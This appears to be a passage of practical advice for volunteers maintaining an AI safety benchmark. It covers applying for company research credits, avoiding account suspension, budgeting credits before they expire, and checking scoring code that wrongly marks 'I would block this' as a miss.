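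If Anthropic doesn't reply to an application for safety credits, the answer is no. The volunteers can apply again after significant time has passed, which Anthropic doesn't define, so they might wait for the 5 April review and include results from the February release. For Claude for Open Source, Anthropic sets no timetable and may disregard duplicate applications, so a maintainer who hears nothing should wait rather than resend the form.

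OpenAI emails every research applicant after a review, so hearing nothing may mean something has gone wrong. During the pause in late 2024, two applicants reported in *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply* that their submissions had disappeared from the portal. The partner should save a copy of the application and check its status in the portal in April.

**Suspension.** Anthropic counts violations across an organisation's whole account, so a careless test by one volunteer could get both suspended. They should agree in advance which requests to send to Claude, and they should copy their results elsewhere after every run. If they appeal a suspension, they can attach their application to show that they told Anthropic what they planned to send.

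**Expiry and shortage.** OpenAI credits that arrive in mid-May 2027 expire in May 2028, and OpenAI won't restore them. The May, August and November releases should use $600 of the $1,000. If the volunteers have more than half left after the November release, they could spend $500 on one run of an agent suite. If they run out of Anthropic credits shortly before a major conference, they can email the programme, which invites such urgent requests.

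Companies may stop taking applications once a programme is full, as Anthropic did with Claude Startups, so a startup should write its application before the next intake opens. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund page had a form for researchers interested in future rounds. The volunteers can ask the Forum whether it still keeps a list of interested researchers.

**Dependence on one company's models.** A suite that works properly with only one company's models still produces scores for the others, so the problem is easy to miss. Suppose the volunteers write the scoring code while using Claude, which answers "block" as instructed. Another model writes "I would block this", and the code counts the answer as a miss, so that model looks like a worse filter even though it made the right decision. Before each release, the volunteers should run a $4 sample on every model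 and read 50 of the answers the code marked wrong.
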